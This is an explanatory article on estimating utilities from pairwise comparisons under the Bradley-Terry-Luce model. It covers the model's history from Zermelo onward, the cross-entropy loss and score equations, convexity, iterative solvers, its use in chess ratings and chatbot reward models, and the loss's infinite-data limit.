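# Maximum likelihood estimation of utilities from pairwise comparisons under the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, and its infinite-data limit

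## What is being estimated, and from what kind of data?

Maximum likelihood estimation under the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model uses answers to the question "which of these two do you prefer?" to estimate a numerical score for each item. Chess federations, food technologists and market researchers have long used related methods to rate players and products. AI developers use BTL estimation to train reward models, programs that score a chatbot's responses in place of a human judge. The infinite-data limit is the result the method approaches as the number of answers grows without bound. Random sampling error vanishes in that limit, so any remaining error comes from the method's assumptions.

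The data are m comparisons between pairs of *alternatives* from a finite set A of size n, each recording which of the two won. The alternatives might be chess players, with each game as a comparison, or a chatbot's possible responses to a prompt, with a rater reading two and picking one. Asking for a choice between two makes sense where no natural measuring scale exists. Ralph Bradley, one of the statisticians the model is named after, came to the subject from taste tests. His *Paired Comparisons* (1982) explains that people judge tastes, odours and colours more easily, and tire less, when they face only a few samples at a time.

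The same two players can meet again with the opposite result, and two raters can disagree about the same two responses. The standard set-up therefore gives each pair a fixed *comparison probability* p(a,b), the probability that a wins when a and b meet. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) describe this set-up for chatbots in *Distributional Preference Learning*. One of the two must win, so p(a,b) + p(b,a) = 1, and by convention p(a,a) = 1/2. The set-up makes the simplifying assumption that the order of presentation has no effect. In chess, the player with the white pieces has an advantage, and Glickman mentions in *Introductory note to 1928*, a commentary on the paper where the model first appeared, that adding a term for this advantage has become a standard extension.

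The method estimates a *utility function* u, which assigns a real number to each alternative, with higher numbers meaning more preferred. We can't observe u directly. If judges were perfectly consistent, a would beat b every time u(a) exceeded u(b), and we could recover only a ranking from their answers. Inconsistency lets us estimate distances too, because a player who wins 55% of games against a rival is presumably closer to that rival in utility than one who wins 95%. Converting these percentages into distances requires a rule that links the two, and the BTL model is one such rule.

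### The model in two forms

In its older form the model gives each alternative a positive *strength* w, and the probability of winning is the alternative's share of the combined strength:

p(a,b) = w_a / (w_a + w_b)

An alternative of strength 3 beats one of strength 1 three times in four. The second form takes logarithms. Put u(a) = log w_a, with natural logarithms here and throughout, and the same probability becomes

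p(a,b) = σ(u(a) - u(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(-x)).

The function σ is the *logistic function*. It takes any utility difference, positive or negative, and returns a number between 0 and 1.

| Utility gap u(a) - u(b) | p(a,b) | Odds on a |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 20 to 1 |

Negating the gap gives the complementary probability, so a gap of -1 means a 27% chance of winning. The *log-odds*, log(p/(1-p)), convert a probability p back into a gap. Under the BTL model, the log-odds of a over b equal u(a) - u(b).

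The last column of the table shows the model's central assumption. Utility gaps add, so odds multiply. If a beats b at odds of 2 to 1, and b beats c at 3 to 1, then a must beat c at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) credits I. J. Good with showing in 1955 that this multiplication rule is enough to derive the whole model. The rule is restrictive. Twenty players form 190 pairs, each of which could otherwise have its own probability, but under the model 19 free numbers determine all 190. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the general reduction, from n(n-1)/2 numbers to n - 1, and cites rock-paper-scissors as a case that no utility function can reproduce.

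### Origins

The model first appeared in a paper on chess tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung* (1929, though Glickman's commentary dates it to 1928), roughly "the calculation of tournament results as a maximum problem in probability theory". Zermelo wanted to rate players who had not all met equally often, since counting wins in that case is unfair to those who faced harder opponents. He tried the method on the New York Masters' Tournament of 1924. According to Glickman, the field then stayed mostly dormant for about 25 years, and the researchers who revived it may not have known of Zermelo's work.

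Bradley and Milton Terry found the model again in 1952. In one of their examples, which Bradley retells, two judges tasted roast pork from hogs fed three different diets, and each judge compared each pair of diets five times. The judges disagreed about the first diet, which won one of its ten comparisons with one judge and seven of ten with the other. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula from a general axiom about choice, that the odds between two options do not depend on what other options are available, and his name was added to the model. The model also returned to chess through Arpad Elo's rating system, which the World Chess Federation adopted in the early 1970s.

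Its use on language models is more recent. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect raters' choices between pairs of responses and fit a reward model to them, with the reward as the utility. Fang and colleagues cite papers from 2017 and 2022 as the prominent examples. The formula above still applies, but u is now a function of the prompt and the response, so it can score responses no rater has seen. Public chatbot rankings also use the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, but the alternatives are the chatbots themselves, and each comparison is a user's choice between two chatbots' answers to the same prompt.

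### Only differences count

The probabilities depend only on the differences u(a) - u(b), so adding 5 to every utility leaves every p(a,b) unchanged. No amount of data can therefore distinguish u from u + 5, and statisticians call the utilities *identifiable* only up to a common additive constant. For example, a reward of 3.2 for a chatbot's response is meaningful only relative to the rewards of other responses. If another response has a reward of 2.2, the first should beat it 73% of the time.

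To report definite numbers one has to pin the constant down. Two conventions are common. One makes the utilities sum to zero, so that each is a distance from the average alternative. The other picks a reference alternative and sets its utility to zero. (Older papers, working with strengths, often make the strengths sum to one instead. This picks a different constant but leaves the differences alone.)

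The choice of convention does not affect the fitted probabilities, but it does affect the error bars on the utilities. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, proved that, with many comparisons, the sum-to-zero convention gives the smallest total variance of the estimated utilities, and they recommend it for that reason. If one reference alternative's utility is set to zero instead, every other utility is measured as a difference from it, so all the estimates are uncertain when the reference appears in few comparisons.

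### What one unit of utility means

The constant is arbitrary, but the size of a utility gap still needs an interpretation. The usual one goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who in 1927 modeled a judge as comparing two noisy impressions. The judge perceives u(a) + ε_a and u(b) + ε_b, where the ε's are independent random errors, and chooses the larger. Thurstone assumed Gaussian errors, which lead to a slightly different model. The BTL model follows if the errors instead have a *Gumbel distribution*, a lopsided bell shape that arises as the distribution of the largest of many independent draws.

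The derivation is short, and Hamilton and colleagues give a version of it. With standard Gumbel errors, the probability that the impression of b falls below some level x is exp(-w_b exp(-x)), with w_b = exp(u(b)) as before. Alternative a wins when the impression of b falls below the impression of a, so one averages this expression over the possible impressions of a:

p(a,b) = ∫ exp(-w_b exp(-x)) · w_a exp(-x) exp(-w_a exp(-x)) dx = w_a / (w_a + w_b)

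The integrand equals w_a/(w_a + w_b) times the density of a Gumbel variable with strength w_a + w_b. Since a density integrates to 1, the integral equals w_a/(w_a + w_b).

If the errors are s times as large, the same calculation gives p(a,b) = σ((u(a) - u(b))/s). Doubling both s and every utility leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (Li and Xu, 2026) uses this invariance to justify fixing the noise scale in advance instead of estimating it along with the utilities. The usual choice is s = 1, which measures utility in units of the noise scale. Each error then has a standard deviation of π/√6, about 1.28, so a utility gap of one unit is slightly under 0.8 standard deviations. Chess ratings also fix the scale by convention, but use a different unit. In the logistic version of Elo's system, a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so one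 unit of utility at s = 1 is about 174 points.

Bierlaire's *Note on the scale parameter* warns that a scale still exists even when it cannot be identified from data. Suppose a careful rater and a hurried one hold the same opinion of two responses, but the hurried rater's errors are twice as large. The careful rater prefers the better response 88% of the time and the hurried one 73%. If the model is fitted to each rater separately with s = 1, the estimated utility gap is 2 for the careful rater and 1 for the hurried one. The estimated gap therefore depends on both how much better one alternative is and how reliably raters notice, so gaps from two groups of raters are comparable only if the groups are about equally noisy.

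If all the data are pairwise comparisons, there is little reason to take the Gumbel errors literally. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, showed that other, rather contrived, error distributions produce exactly the same pairwise probabilities, because only the difference of the two errors has to follow the logistic curve. If people also choose among three alternatives at a time, the Gumbel distribution is the only candidate. Bradley reports that even Thurstone's model, which has Gaussian errors, gives very similar results to the Bradley-Terry-Luce model in applications.

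### Likelihood

Maximum likelihood estimates utilities from a list of winners. Suppose a and b have played four games, and a won the first three and b won the fourth. If p(a,b) were 0.5, the probability of these results would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625. If p(a,b) were 0.9, it would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0729, and at 0.75 it would be 0.1055. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed results as a function of the unknown utilities. Maximising it means finding the utilities that make those results most probable. Here the best value of p(a,b) is 0.75, the share of games that a won, so the estimated utility gap is the log-odds, log(0.75/0.25) = log 3, or about 1.10.

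The likelihood is the probability of the data given the utilities u. Calculating the probability that the utilities are correct given the data would also require a prior belief about u, which plain maximum likelihood does not use. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities of the separate answers if, once the utilities are fixed, no answer influences another.

With two alternatives, the estimated probability that one is preferred to the other is just the observed frequency. With more than two, each utility affects the probabilities for several pairs, so the estimates generally can't match every observed frequency exactly. Bradley gives the example of a taste test of four variations of one product, with 372 comparisons. The maximum likelihood strengths are 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143, which correspond to utilities of -0.65, 0.92, 0.10 and -0.37 when the utilities are shifted to sum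 to zero.

| Pair | Comparisons | Observed share of wins for the first | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 1 | 140 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 3 against 1 | 54 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 4 against 1 | 57 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 2 against 3 | 63 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| 2 against 4 | 58 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 3 against 4 | 0 | none | 0.62 |

Three free numbers cannot match five observed shares exactly, and the fit misses each share by two to five percentage points. Other utilities would match any one row better but give the table as a whole a lower likelihood. (Software usually minimises a loss, the negative logarithm of the likelihood averaged over the answers, which gives the same solution.) The modelling assumption makes it possible to estimate the last row. Nobody in the experiment tasted variations 3 and 4 against each other, so the figure of 0.62 comes entirely from how each of them did against 1 and 2.

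## How does maximum likelihood turn comparisons into a loss?

Maximum likelihood estimation turns a list of answers into one function of the utilities, the *cross-entropy loss*. The utilities that minimize this loss are the *maximum likelihood estimate* (MLE). The same method fits the strengths of the four food samples in the taste test and the utilities in a reward model.

### From one answer to the whole list

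Number the answers from 1 to m, and let a_i be the winner of answer i and b_i the loser. Under the BTL model, candidate utilities û give answer i the probability

σ(û(a_i) - û(b_i)).

The likelihood of the whole list is the product of these probabilities:

σ(û(a_1) - û(b_1)) × σ(û(a_2) - û(b_2)) × ... × σ(û(a_m) - û(b_m)).

This product is awkward to work with. If all utilities are equal, every factor is 1/2, and the 372 answers of the taste test have a likelihood of about 10 to the power -112. With 1,100 answers the product would be too small for a computer to store in the usual number format. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and because the logarithm is an increasing function, the best utilities stay the same. Changing the sign turns the maximum into a minimum, which is what optimisation software looks for. Dividing by m gives an average per answer, so that data sets of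 different sizes have comparable losses. The result is

L(û) = -(1/m) Σ_i log σ(û(a_i) - û(b_i)).

The loss for each answer is -log σ(gap), where the gap is the winner's utility minus the loser's. A gap of 0 gives a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. A gap of 2 gives a loss of only 0.13, but if the answer goes the other way, the gap is -2 and the loss is 2.13. When the gap is large and negative, the loss is close to the gap's absolute value (5.01 for a gap of -5). Equal utilities give a loss of 0.69 whatever the answers, so a model with a higher average loss predicts the answers worse than a coin toss.

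### Grouping the answers by pair

When the same pair meets many times, many terms of the sum are identical. Let k(a,b) be the number of times a beat b, m(a,b) the number of times they met, and f(a,b) = k(a,b)/m(a,b) the fraction of those meetings that a won. Write p̂(a,b) for the fitted probability σ(û(a) - û(b)). Collecting terms gives

L(û) = Σ_pairs (m(a,b)/m) × [ -f(a,b) log p̂(a,b) - f(b,a) log p̂(b,a) ].

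The expression in brackets is the *cross-entropy* between the observed win fractions and the fitted probabilities, which gives the loss its name. The loss weights each pair in proportion to how often it was compared. Siththaranjan and colleagues write the loss with the true probabilities p(a,b) in place of f(a,b), the form it approaches as the number of comparisons grows.

The cross-entropy for a single pair is lowest when p̂(a,b) = f(a,b). Its value there is the *entropy* of the observed fractions, which measures how unpredictable the answers are and is zero only if one side won every time. No choice of utilities can push the loss below the average entropy of the pairs. In the taste test this lower bound is 0.552, and the maximum likelihood fit has a loss of 0.555. Three free utilities therefore fit the data almost as well as a separate probability for each of the five pairs compared.

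Two alternatives are simple enough to work by hand. Suppose a beat b in 7 of 10 comparisons, and let d = û(a) - û(b). The loss is

L(d) = -0.7 log σ(d) - 0.3 log σ(-d),

and its derivative is σ(d) - 0.7. Setting this to zero gives σ(d) = 0.7, so d = log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. If the utilities have to sum to zero, they are 0.42 and -0.42. The loss is 0.611 at this gap, compared with 0.693 at a gap of 0 and 0.727 at a gap of 2. A gap of 2 has the right sign but is still worse than no gap at all, because it makes the three losses too improbable.

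### The same loss in logistic regression and reward models

Logistic regression is the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. It models the probability of a "yes" as σ(β·x), where x is a vector of inputs and β is a vector of coefficients. Fang and colleagues explain that BTL estimation is a special case. The input for a comparison of a with b is e_a - e_b, a vector with 1 in the position of a, -1 in the position of b and 0 elsewhere. In the taste test, a comparison of variation 2 with variation 4 has the input (0, 1, 0, -1). The dot product of this vector with the vector of utilities is û(2) - û(4), so the regression coefficients are the utilities.

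Any logistic regression program can therefore fit the model if the user fixes one utility at zero and leaves out the constant term that most programs add by default. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, notes that with suitably defined inputs a constant term measures the advantage of playing at home. This is useful for football, but the term doesn't belong in the model when the order of the two names means nothing. Hunter adds that logistic regression can't fit the extensions of the model that allow ties.

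Reward models use the same loss. In the form Fang and colleagues give, a shared reward function r takes the place of the separate utilities. A rater's choice then costs

-log σ(r(winner) - r(loser)),

where both responses answer the same prompt. Grouping by pair is no help here. HH-RLHF, a public data set of choices between chatbot responses, has about 160,000 comparisons among 320,000 responses, so a typical response appears once and its observed win fraction is 0 or 1. Chatbot Arena, one of the public chatbot rankings, is at the other extreme. Fang and colleagues list 136,000 comparisons among 53 chatbots, which comes to about 100 for each possible pair. Separate utilities work well for the 53 chatbots. For the 320,000 responses they would be useless, because nothing would connect a response to any other except its one opponent. The shared function r, usually a neural network, makes the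 connection.

### Expected wins equal observed wins

The derivative of -log σ(x) is -(1 - σ(x)), so each comparison pushes the winner's utility up and the loser's down with a strength of 1 - σ(gap), where the gap is the winner's utility minus the loser's. The strength is 0.05 for a result that has a 95% probability under the current utilities, and 0.95 for the opposite result. At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to each utility is zero, so the upward and downward pushes on each utility balance.

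Elo's chess ratings apply this pull after each game. The winner's rating rises by a fixed multiple of 1 - σ(gap), and the loser's falls by the same amount. Fang and colleagues cite work that interprets this as *stochastic gradient descent* on the BTL loss, which takes a small downhill step after each piece of data. The updates therefore tend to move the ratings toward the maximum likelihood estimate without solving for it.

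To solve for it, add up the pulls on a single alternative a. Against an opponent b, the k(a,b) wins contribute -k(a,b)(1 - p̂(a,b)) and the k(b,a) losses contribute k(b,a) p̂(a,b). Together they make m(a,b) p̂(a,b) - k(a,b). Summing over opponents and dividing by m gives the derivative:

∂L/∂û(a) = (1/m) [ Σ_b m(a,b) p̂(a,b) - K(a) ],

where K(a) is the total number of comparisons that a won. The sum in the brackets is the number of wins to expect for a, given its opponents and the utilities û. Setting the derivative to zero for every alternative gives the *score equations*:

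Σ_b m(a,b) p̂(a,b) = K(a) for every a in A.

At the maximum likelihood estimate, each item's expected number of wins equals its observed number. This gives n equations, but expected and observed wins both sum to the total number of comparisons, so one equation follows from the others. That leaves n - 1 equations for the n - 1 free utility differences.

The taste test shows what the equations do and don't require. The expected wins below are calculated from Bradley's fitted strengths, which he rounded to three decimals, so some totals are slightly off.

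| Variation | Observed wins, by opponent | Total | Expected wins, by opponent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 over 2, 15 over 3, 23 over 4 | 66 | 24.1, 17.3, 24.5 | 65.9 |
| 2 | 112 over 1, 46 over 3, 47 over 4 | 205 | 115.9, 43.7, 45.5 | 205.1 |
| 3 | 39 over 1, 17 over 2 | 56 | 36.7, 19.3 | 56.0 |
| 4 | 34 over 1, 11 over 2 | 45 | 32.5, 12.5 | 45.0 |

Every individual entry is off by between one and four wins, but the errors cancel in each row.

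The answers enter the log-likelihood, and therefore the score equations, only through the totals K(a). Once the schedule of comparisons is set, it doesn't matter which opponents an alternative beat. If variation 1 had won ten more of its comparisons with variation 2, variation 2 ten more with variation 3, and variation 3 ten more with variation 1, the totals would be the same, and so would the estimate and the loss at every û. But the entropy floor would fall from 0.552 to 0.503, so the fit would be further from the data, and this could not be detected from the loss alone.

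If every pair is compared equally often, as in a round-robin tournament, the win totals alone determine the estimate. The ranking by utility is then the ranking by wins, since a higher utility means a better chance against every opponent. With an uneven schedule, the two rankings can differ. Variation 1 has more wins than variation 3 (66 against 56) but a lower utility, because its wins came from 251 comparisons and variation 3's came from 117. Zermelo's chess tournaments also had uneven schedules.

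Maximizing entropy is another way to arrive at the same probabilities. Fang and colleagues report that, of all the sets of pairwise probabilities that reproduce the observed win totals, the BTL probabilities have the greatest total entropy, meaning they assume the least beyond those totals. This is a reason to use the model even if nobody believes in noisy impressions with Gumbel errors, but only if the win totals are the part of the data worth preserving.

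### Convexity

If the loss had several local minima, a solution to the score equations might not give the lowest loss. This can't happen if the loss is *convex*, meaning that the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph.

To show that the loss is convex, write f(x) = -log σ(x) for the cost of an answer with gap x. Its second derivative is

f''(x) = σ(x)(1 - σ(x)),

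which is positive for every x. Now start at some utilities û and move in a straight line, changing each û(a) at a constant rate v(a). The gap between a and b changes at the rate v(a) - v(b), so the second derivative of the loss along this line is

(1/m) Σ_pairs m(a,b) p̂(a,b)(1 - p̂(a,b)) (v(a) - v(b))².

No term is negative, so the loss is convex. Any utilities that satisfy the score equations are therefore a global minimum. (The strengths w = exp(u) lack this property. A defeat by an opponent of strength 1 costs log(1 + w), which curves the wrong way, so Hunter switches to logarithms before proving the result.)

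*Strict* convexity also requires the line between any two points on the graph to lie above the graph everywhere in between, which rules out two separate minimisers. It fails if the sum in the formula is zero for some nonzero v, which happens when v(a) = v(b) for every pair that met. This is always true when v is the same for all alternatives, so adding a constant to every utility leaves the loss unchanged. The loss can therefore be strictly convex only in the utility differences. Even this fails if the alternatives split into two groups that never met, because one whole group can then be shifted relative to the other without changing the loss. Hunter proved that, with one utility fixed at zero, the loss is strictly convex exactly when no such split exists.

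Proposition A.1 of Siththaranjan and colleagues omits the qualification and states that the loss is strictly convex in all the utilities. It can't be, because the loss is constant along the line segment from û to û + 5. The proof correctly shows that f is strictly convex as a function of a single gap. It then asserts that composing with any affine map (a linear map plus a constant) preserves strict convexity. This holds only for one-to-one maps, and many different sets of utilities produce the same gap. The error doesn't affect the paper's main theorem, which concerns the loss plus a ridge penalty, (λ/2) times the sum of squared utilities. The penalty is strongly convex, and adding a convex function to it gives a strongly convex sum.

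Convexity also doesn't guarantee that a minimum exists. The function exp(-x) is convex but has no minimum, because it keeps decreasing as x grows. Similarly, if one alternative wins all its comparisons, raising its utility always lowers the loss. The methods below need data for which a minimiser exists.

### Solving the score equations

With more than two alternatives there is generally no formula for the solution, so one has to approach it step by step. Zermelo's method from the 1920s is still in use. In terms of strengths, the score equation for a is K(a) = Σ_b m(a,b) w_a/(w_a + w_b), which rearranges to

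w_a = K(a) / Σ_b [ m(a,b)/(w_a + w_b) ].

Because the unknown w_a appears on both sides of the equation, Zermelo's iteration computes the right-hand side from the current strengths, takes the result as the new w_a, and repeats until the strengths converge. If all strengths start at 1 and are updated simultaneously, the first pass sets each alternative's strength to twice its win rate. Later passes adjust for the strengths of the alternatives it was compared with.

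It isn't obvious that this should work, since many iterations of this kind wander off. Hunter explains it as an example of an *MM algorithm* (for minorization-maximization), which replaces a hard function with a sequence of easy ones. In terms of the loss, the difficulty is the term log(w_a + w_b), which ties the two strengths together. Let s be the current value of w_a + w_b. The graph of a logarithm lies below each of its tangent lines, so

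log(w_a + w_b) ≤ log s + (w_a + w_b)/s - 1,

with equality at the current strengths. Substituting the right-hand side for the left gives a new function that lies above the loss everywhere and touches it at the current point. Minimising the new function can't raise the loss. It is also easy, because each strength now appears in separate terms, and setting the derivative for w_a to zero gives exactly Zermelo's formula. Hunter proved that when the loss has a minimiser, the iteration converges to it from any starting point.

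The classical alternative is Newton's method (also called Newton-Raphson), which uses second derivatives to take larger steps in better directions. Each step requires solving a system of n - 1 linear equations, and the work grows as the cube of n. Hunter compared the two methods on the 2002 NASCAR season, using an extension of the model that handles whole finishing orders for 83 drivers. Newton's method performed poorly by itself, so he substituted an MM step whenever a Newton step made the fit worse. With this change, it took 10 steps and 14.45 million arithmetic operations, while the MM algorithm took 26 steps but only 0.22 million operations. He found 26 steps surprisingly few, as MM algorithms often need several hundred.

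Slow convergence is the usual complaint about Zermelo's iteration. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, gets a faster one by rearranging the same equation differently. He separates the wins of a from its losses before solving for w_a:

w_a = Σ_b [ k(a,b) w_b/(w_a + w_b) ] / Σ_b [ k(b,a)/(w_a + w_b) ].

In the taste test, Newman's iteration gets close to the correct ratio of strengths sooner than Zermelo's. Both methods start with all strengths equal and update one strength at a time in numerical order. The ratio of variation 2's strength to variation 1's should end at 4.80. Over the first three rounds, Zermelo's iteration gives 2.56, 3.63 and 4.17, and Newman's gives 6.15, 4.67 and 4.81.

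On larger problems the gap can be much wider. Newman simulated 50,000 games among 1,000 players and counted the rounds until every player's probability of beating an average player was within one millionth of its final value. Zermelo's iteration took 1,270 rounds on average and the new one took 12, over a hundred times fewer. The gains on real data were smaller, from 3.4 times for plays in American football to 41 times for a study in which people judged which of two faces was older. In the face study, the running time fell from over eight minutes to 11 seconds. Newman proved that the new iteration, updating one strength at a time, reaches the same minimum whenever there is one, but his evidence that it is faster comes only from these measurements.

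Han, Lu and Xu (2026) give part of the explanation in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*. They calculated the factor by which the remaining error shrinks in each round once the strengths are near the solution, and found that the order of updating matters as much as the formula. Newman's iteration always converges from nearby starting points if the strengths are updated one at a time, but it may not converge if they are all updated simultaneously.

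The failure occurs even with the two alternatives from earlier, with 7 wins to 3. Newman's formula reduces to w_a = (7/3) w_b and w_b = (3/7) w_a. If the strengths start equal, updating both simultaneously makes the ratio w_a/w_b equal to 49/9, and the next update returns it to 1. The ratio keeps alternating between these values and never reaches 7/3. Updating w_a first and then w_b gives 7/3 immediately. The same failure can occur whenever the alternatives form two groups and are compared only across groups, as when students answer test questions and each answer counts as a win for the student or for the question.

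Han and colleagues also proved that, for data with this two-group structure, Newman's version is the fastest of a family of iterations that includes Zermelo's. The proof assumes that the win counts equal their expected values under the BTL model and that each round updates all of one group before the other. For general patterns of comparison they could only bound the speed, so most of the evidence for the hundredfold gains is still numerical.

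## What does the loss become with unlimited comparisons of uniformly drawn pairs?

Suppose each question shows a rater one of the n(n-1)/2 pairs, drawn uniformly at random, and the rater prefers a to b with probability p(a,b). Let L_m be the average cross-entropy loss over the first m answers. For any fixed candidate utilities û, the losses on individual answers are independent and identically distributed, so by the law of large numbers L_m(û) approaches the expected loss on a single answer as m grows.

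In the grouped form of the loss, the weight of each pair, m(a,b)/m, approaches 2/(n(n-1)), which is 1/190 for 20 chess players. The observed win fraction f(a,b) approaches p(a,b). The limit is the *population loss*, equation (2) of Siththaranjan and colleagues:

L(û) = 1/(n(n-1)) × Σ_{a≠b} [ -p(a,b) log σ(û(a) - û(b)) - (1 - p(a,b)) log σ(û(b) - û(a)) ]

The sum runs over *ordered* pairs, so it has one term for (a,b) and another for (b,a). These terms are equal, because swapping a and b turns p(a,b) into 1 - p(a,b) and exchanges the two halves of the bracket. Each pair therefore counts twice, and dividing by n(n-1), the number of ordered pairs, gives a plain average. The bracket is the cross-entropy between the true and fitted probabilities for one pair, so the population loss is the average cross-entropy over all pairs.

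Its derivative with respect to one utility is

∂L/∂û(a) = 2/(n(n-1)) × Σ_{b≠a} [ σ(û(a) - û(b)) - p(a,b) ].

Setting this to zero gives the score equations again, with probabilities in place of counts. The fitted probabilities that a beats each other alternative must have the same sum as the true ones. In their appendix, Siththaranjan and colleagues leave out the factor 2/(n(n-1)). Without a penalty, this doesn't change the solution, because the sum must be zero either way. With a ridge penalty, it is equivalent to rescaling λ, by a factor of 190 for 20 alternatives. Their theorem still holds, because it applies to every positive λ.

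### Entropy and divergence

Even someone who knew every p(a,b) exactly could not predict every answer. If that person used the true probability p for a pair, the average cost per answer would be the entropy

H(p) = -p log p - (1-p) log(1-p).

This is largest, at 0.693, for an evenly matched pair. Using a fitted probability q instead of p raises the average cost. The increase is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* from p to q:

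D(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1-p) log((1-p)/(1-q)).

When one adds H(p) and D(p‖q), the terms in log p and log(1-p) cancel, which leaves the cross-entropy. Averaging over pairs gives

L(û) = average of H(p(a,b)) + average of D(p(a,b) ‖ σ(û(a) - û(b))).

The estimate û appears only in the second average, so no choice of utilities can reduce the first. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove this decomposition more generally, for pairs drawn with any frequencies and for utilities that depend on a prompt. In the taste test, with observed fractions in place of true probabilities, the loss exceeded the entropy by 0.003, which was the divergence.

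The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q = p. The proof uses the tangent to the logarithm at 1, which gives log x ≤ x - 1, with equality only at x = 1. Therefore

-D(p‖q) = p log(q/p) + (1-p) log((1-q)/(1-p)) ≤ (q - p) + ((1-q) - (1-p)) = 0.

The extra loss is not symmetric in the true probability p and the fitted probability q. It is 0.33 per answer when p = 0.88 and q = 0.5, but 0.43 when p = 0.5 and q = 0.88. For any p below 1, the extra loss grows without bound as q approaches 1, so an overconfident fit can add far more loss than an underconfident one.

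### Recovering the true utilities

If the BTL model holds, minimising the population loss recovers the true utilities up to a constant. At û = u, every fitted probability equals the true one, so every divergence is zero and the loss equals the average entropy. No utilities can do better. Any other minimiser must also have an average divergence of zero, and an average of non-negative numbers is zero only if each of them is. Hence

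σ(û(a) - û(b)) = σ(u(a) - u(b)) for every pair.

The logistic function is strictly increasing, so û(a) - û(b) = u(a) - u(b). Rearranging gives û(a) - u(a) = û(b) - u(b). The difference between û and u is therefore the same for every alternative, and it is zero if both sets of utilities sum to zero.

If three alternatives a, b and c have true utilities 1, 0 and -1, then a beats b with probability 0.73, as does b against c, and a beats c with probability 0.88. The table gives the cross-entropy of each pair for several candidate estimates.

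| û(a), û(b), û(c) | a and b | a and c | b and c | Population loss | Average divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, -1 | 0.582 | 0.365 | 0.582 | 0.510 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0, -0.5 | 0.609 | 0.432 | 0.609 | 0.550 | 0.040 |
| 2, 0, -2 | 0.665 | 0.495 | 0.665 | 0.608 | 0.098 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.183 |
| 0, 1, -1 | 1.044 | 0.432 | 0.665 | 0.714 | 0.204 |

The true utilities have the lowest loss, 0.510, and utilities of 6, 5 and 4 have the same loss because their differences are the same. Doubling the utilities raises the loss more than halving them does. The last row has a and b in the wrong order, and its loss is higher than that of equal utilities even though it ranks c correctly.

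A loss is hard to judge without knowing the entropy. If the true utilities were 0.5, 0 and -0.5, the answers would be less predictable, and a perfect estimate would have a loss of 0.636. That is higher than the 0.608 in the third row, where every estimated gap is twice the true gap. If two reward models are evaluated on different data sets, the one with the lower loss may simply have had easier pairs to predict.

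The theorem also recovers only the utilities that govern the answers, which may not be the ones a developer wants. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) separates the value a rater would assign to a response after full deliberation from biases such as a liking for familiar formats. If each response has a fixed bias that adds to its value, the BTL model still holds exactly. Suppose a's value after full deliberation is 1 higher than b's, but b's format adds 1.5 to its utility for a hurried rater. The answers then follow a utility gap of -0.5, so unlimited data will put b ahead of a with zero divergence, and nothing in the comparisons will reveal the problem.

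### Why the minimisers converge

The law of large numbers gives L_m(û) → L(û) at each û. But the estimate is the minimiser of L_m, which depends on the whole function, and convergence of functions at each point does not guarantee that their minimisers converge to the minimiser of the limit. For example, a function f_m could equal x² except for a narrow dip down to -1 between 3 and 3 + 1/m. Any given x lies outside the dip once m is large enough, so f_m converges to x² at every point. But the minimiser of f_m converges to 3, while the minimiser of x² is 0.

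Convexity rules out such dips. Between two points, a convex function lies below the chord joining them, and outside that interval it lies above the chord's extension, so its values on a fine grid tightly limit its values in between. Hjort and Pollard (2011), in *Asymptotics for minimisers of convex processes*, use this fact in a lemma showing that if random convex functions converge at each point, their largest discrepancy from the limit over any closed and bounded region also goes to zero.

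Their next lemma applies this to minimisers. Fixing the sum of the utilities at zero gives the population loss L a single minimiser, which we take as the centre of a ball of radius δ. Let h be the smallest amount by which L on the surface of the ball exceeds its value at the centre. If L_m differs from L by less than h/2 throughout the ball, then L_m is higher everywhere on the surface than at the centre. Because L_m is convex, it keeps rising along each ray beyond the surface, so its minimiser must lie inside the ball. For any δ > 0, the probability of this approaches 1 as m grows. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) states the whole result as one theorem for the maximisers of concave functions such as the log-likelihood.

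The argument proves convergence but is a poor guide to its speed. With two alternatives and a true gap of 1, a wins 73.1% of the time. To guarantee an estimate within 0.5 of the true gap, the lemma requires an observed win share within about 0.75 percentage points of that figure. Solving the score equation directly shows that any share between 62% and 82% is enough.

The argument also shows that L_m has a minimiser with probability approaching 1, though it may not have one in a small sample. In the example with three alternatives, c has a 25% chance of winning none of the first ten comparisons, in which case its utility has no finite estimate. After fifty comparisons the chance is about 0.1%. This all requires the population loss to have a minimiser, and it may not have one if some preferences are completely one-sided.

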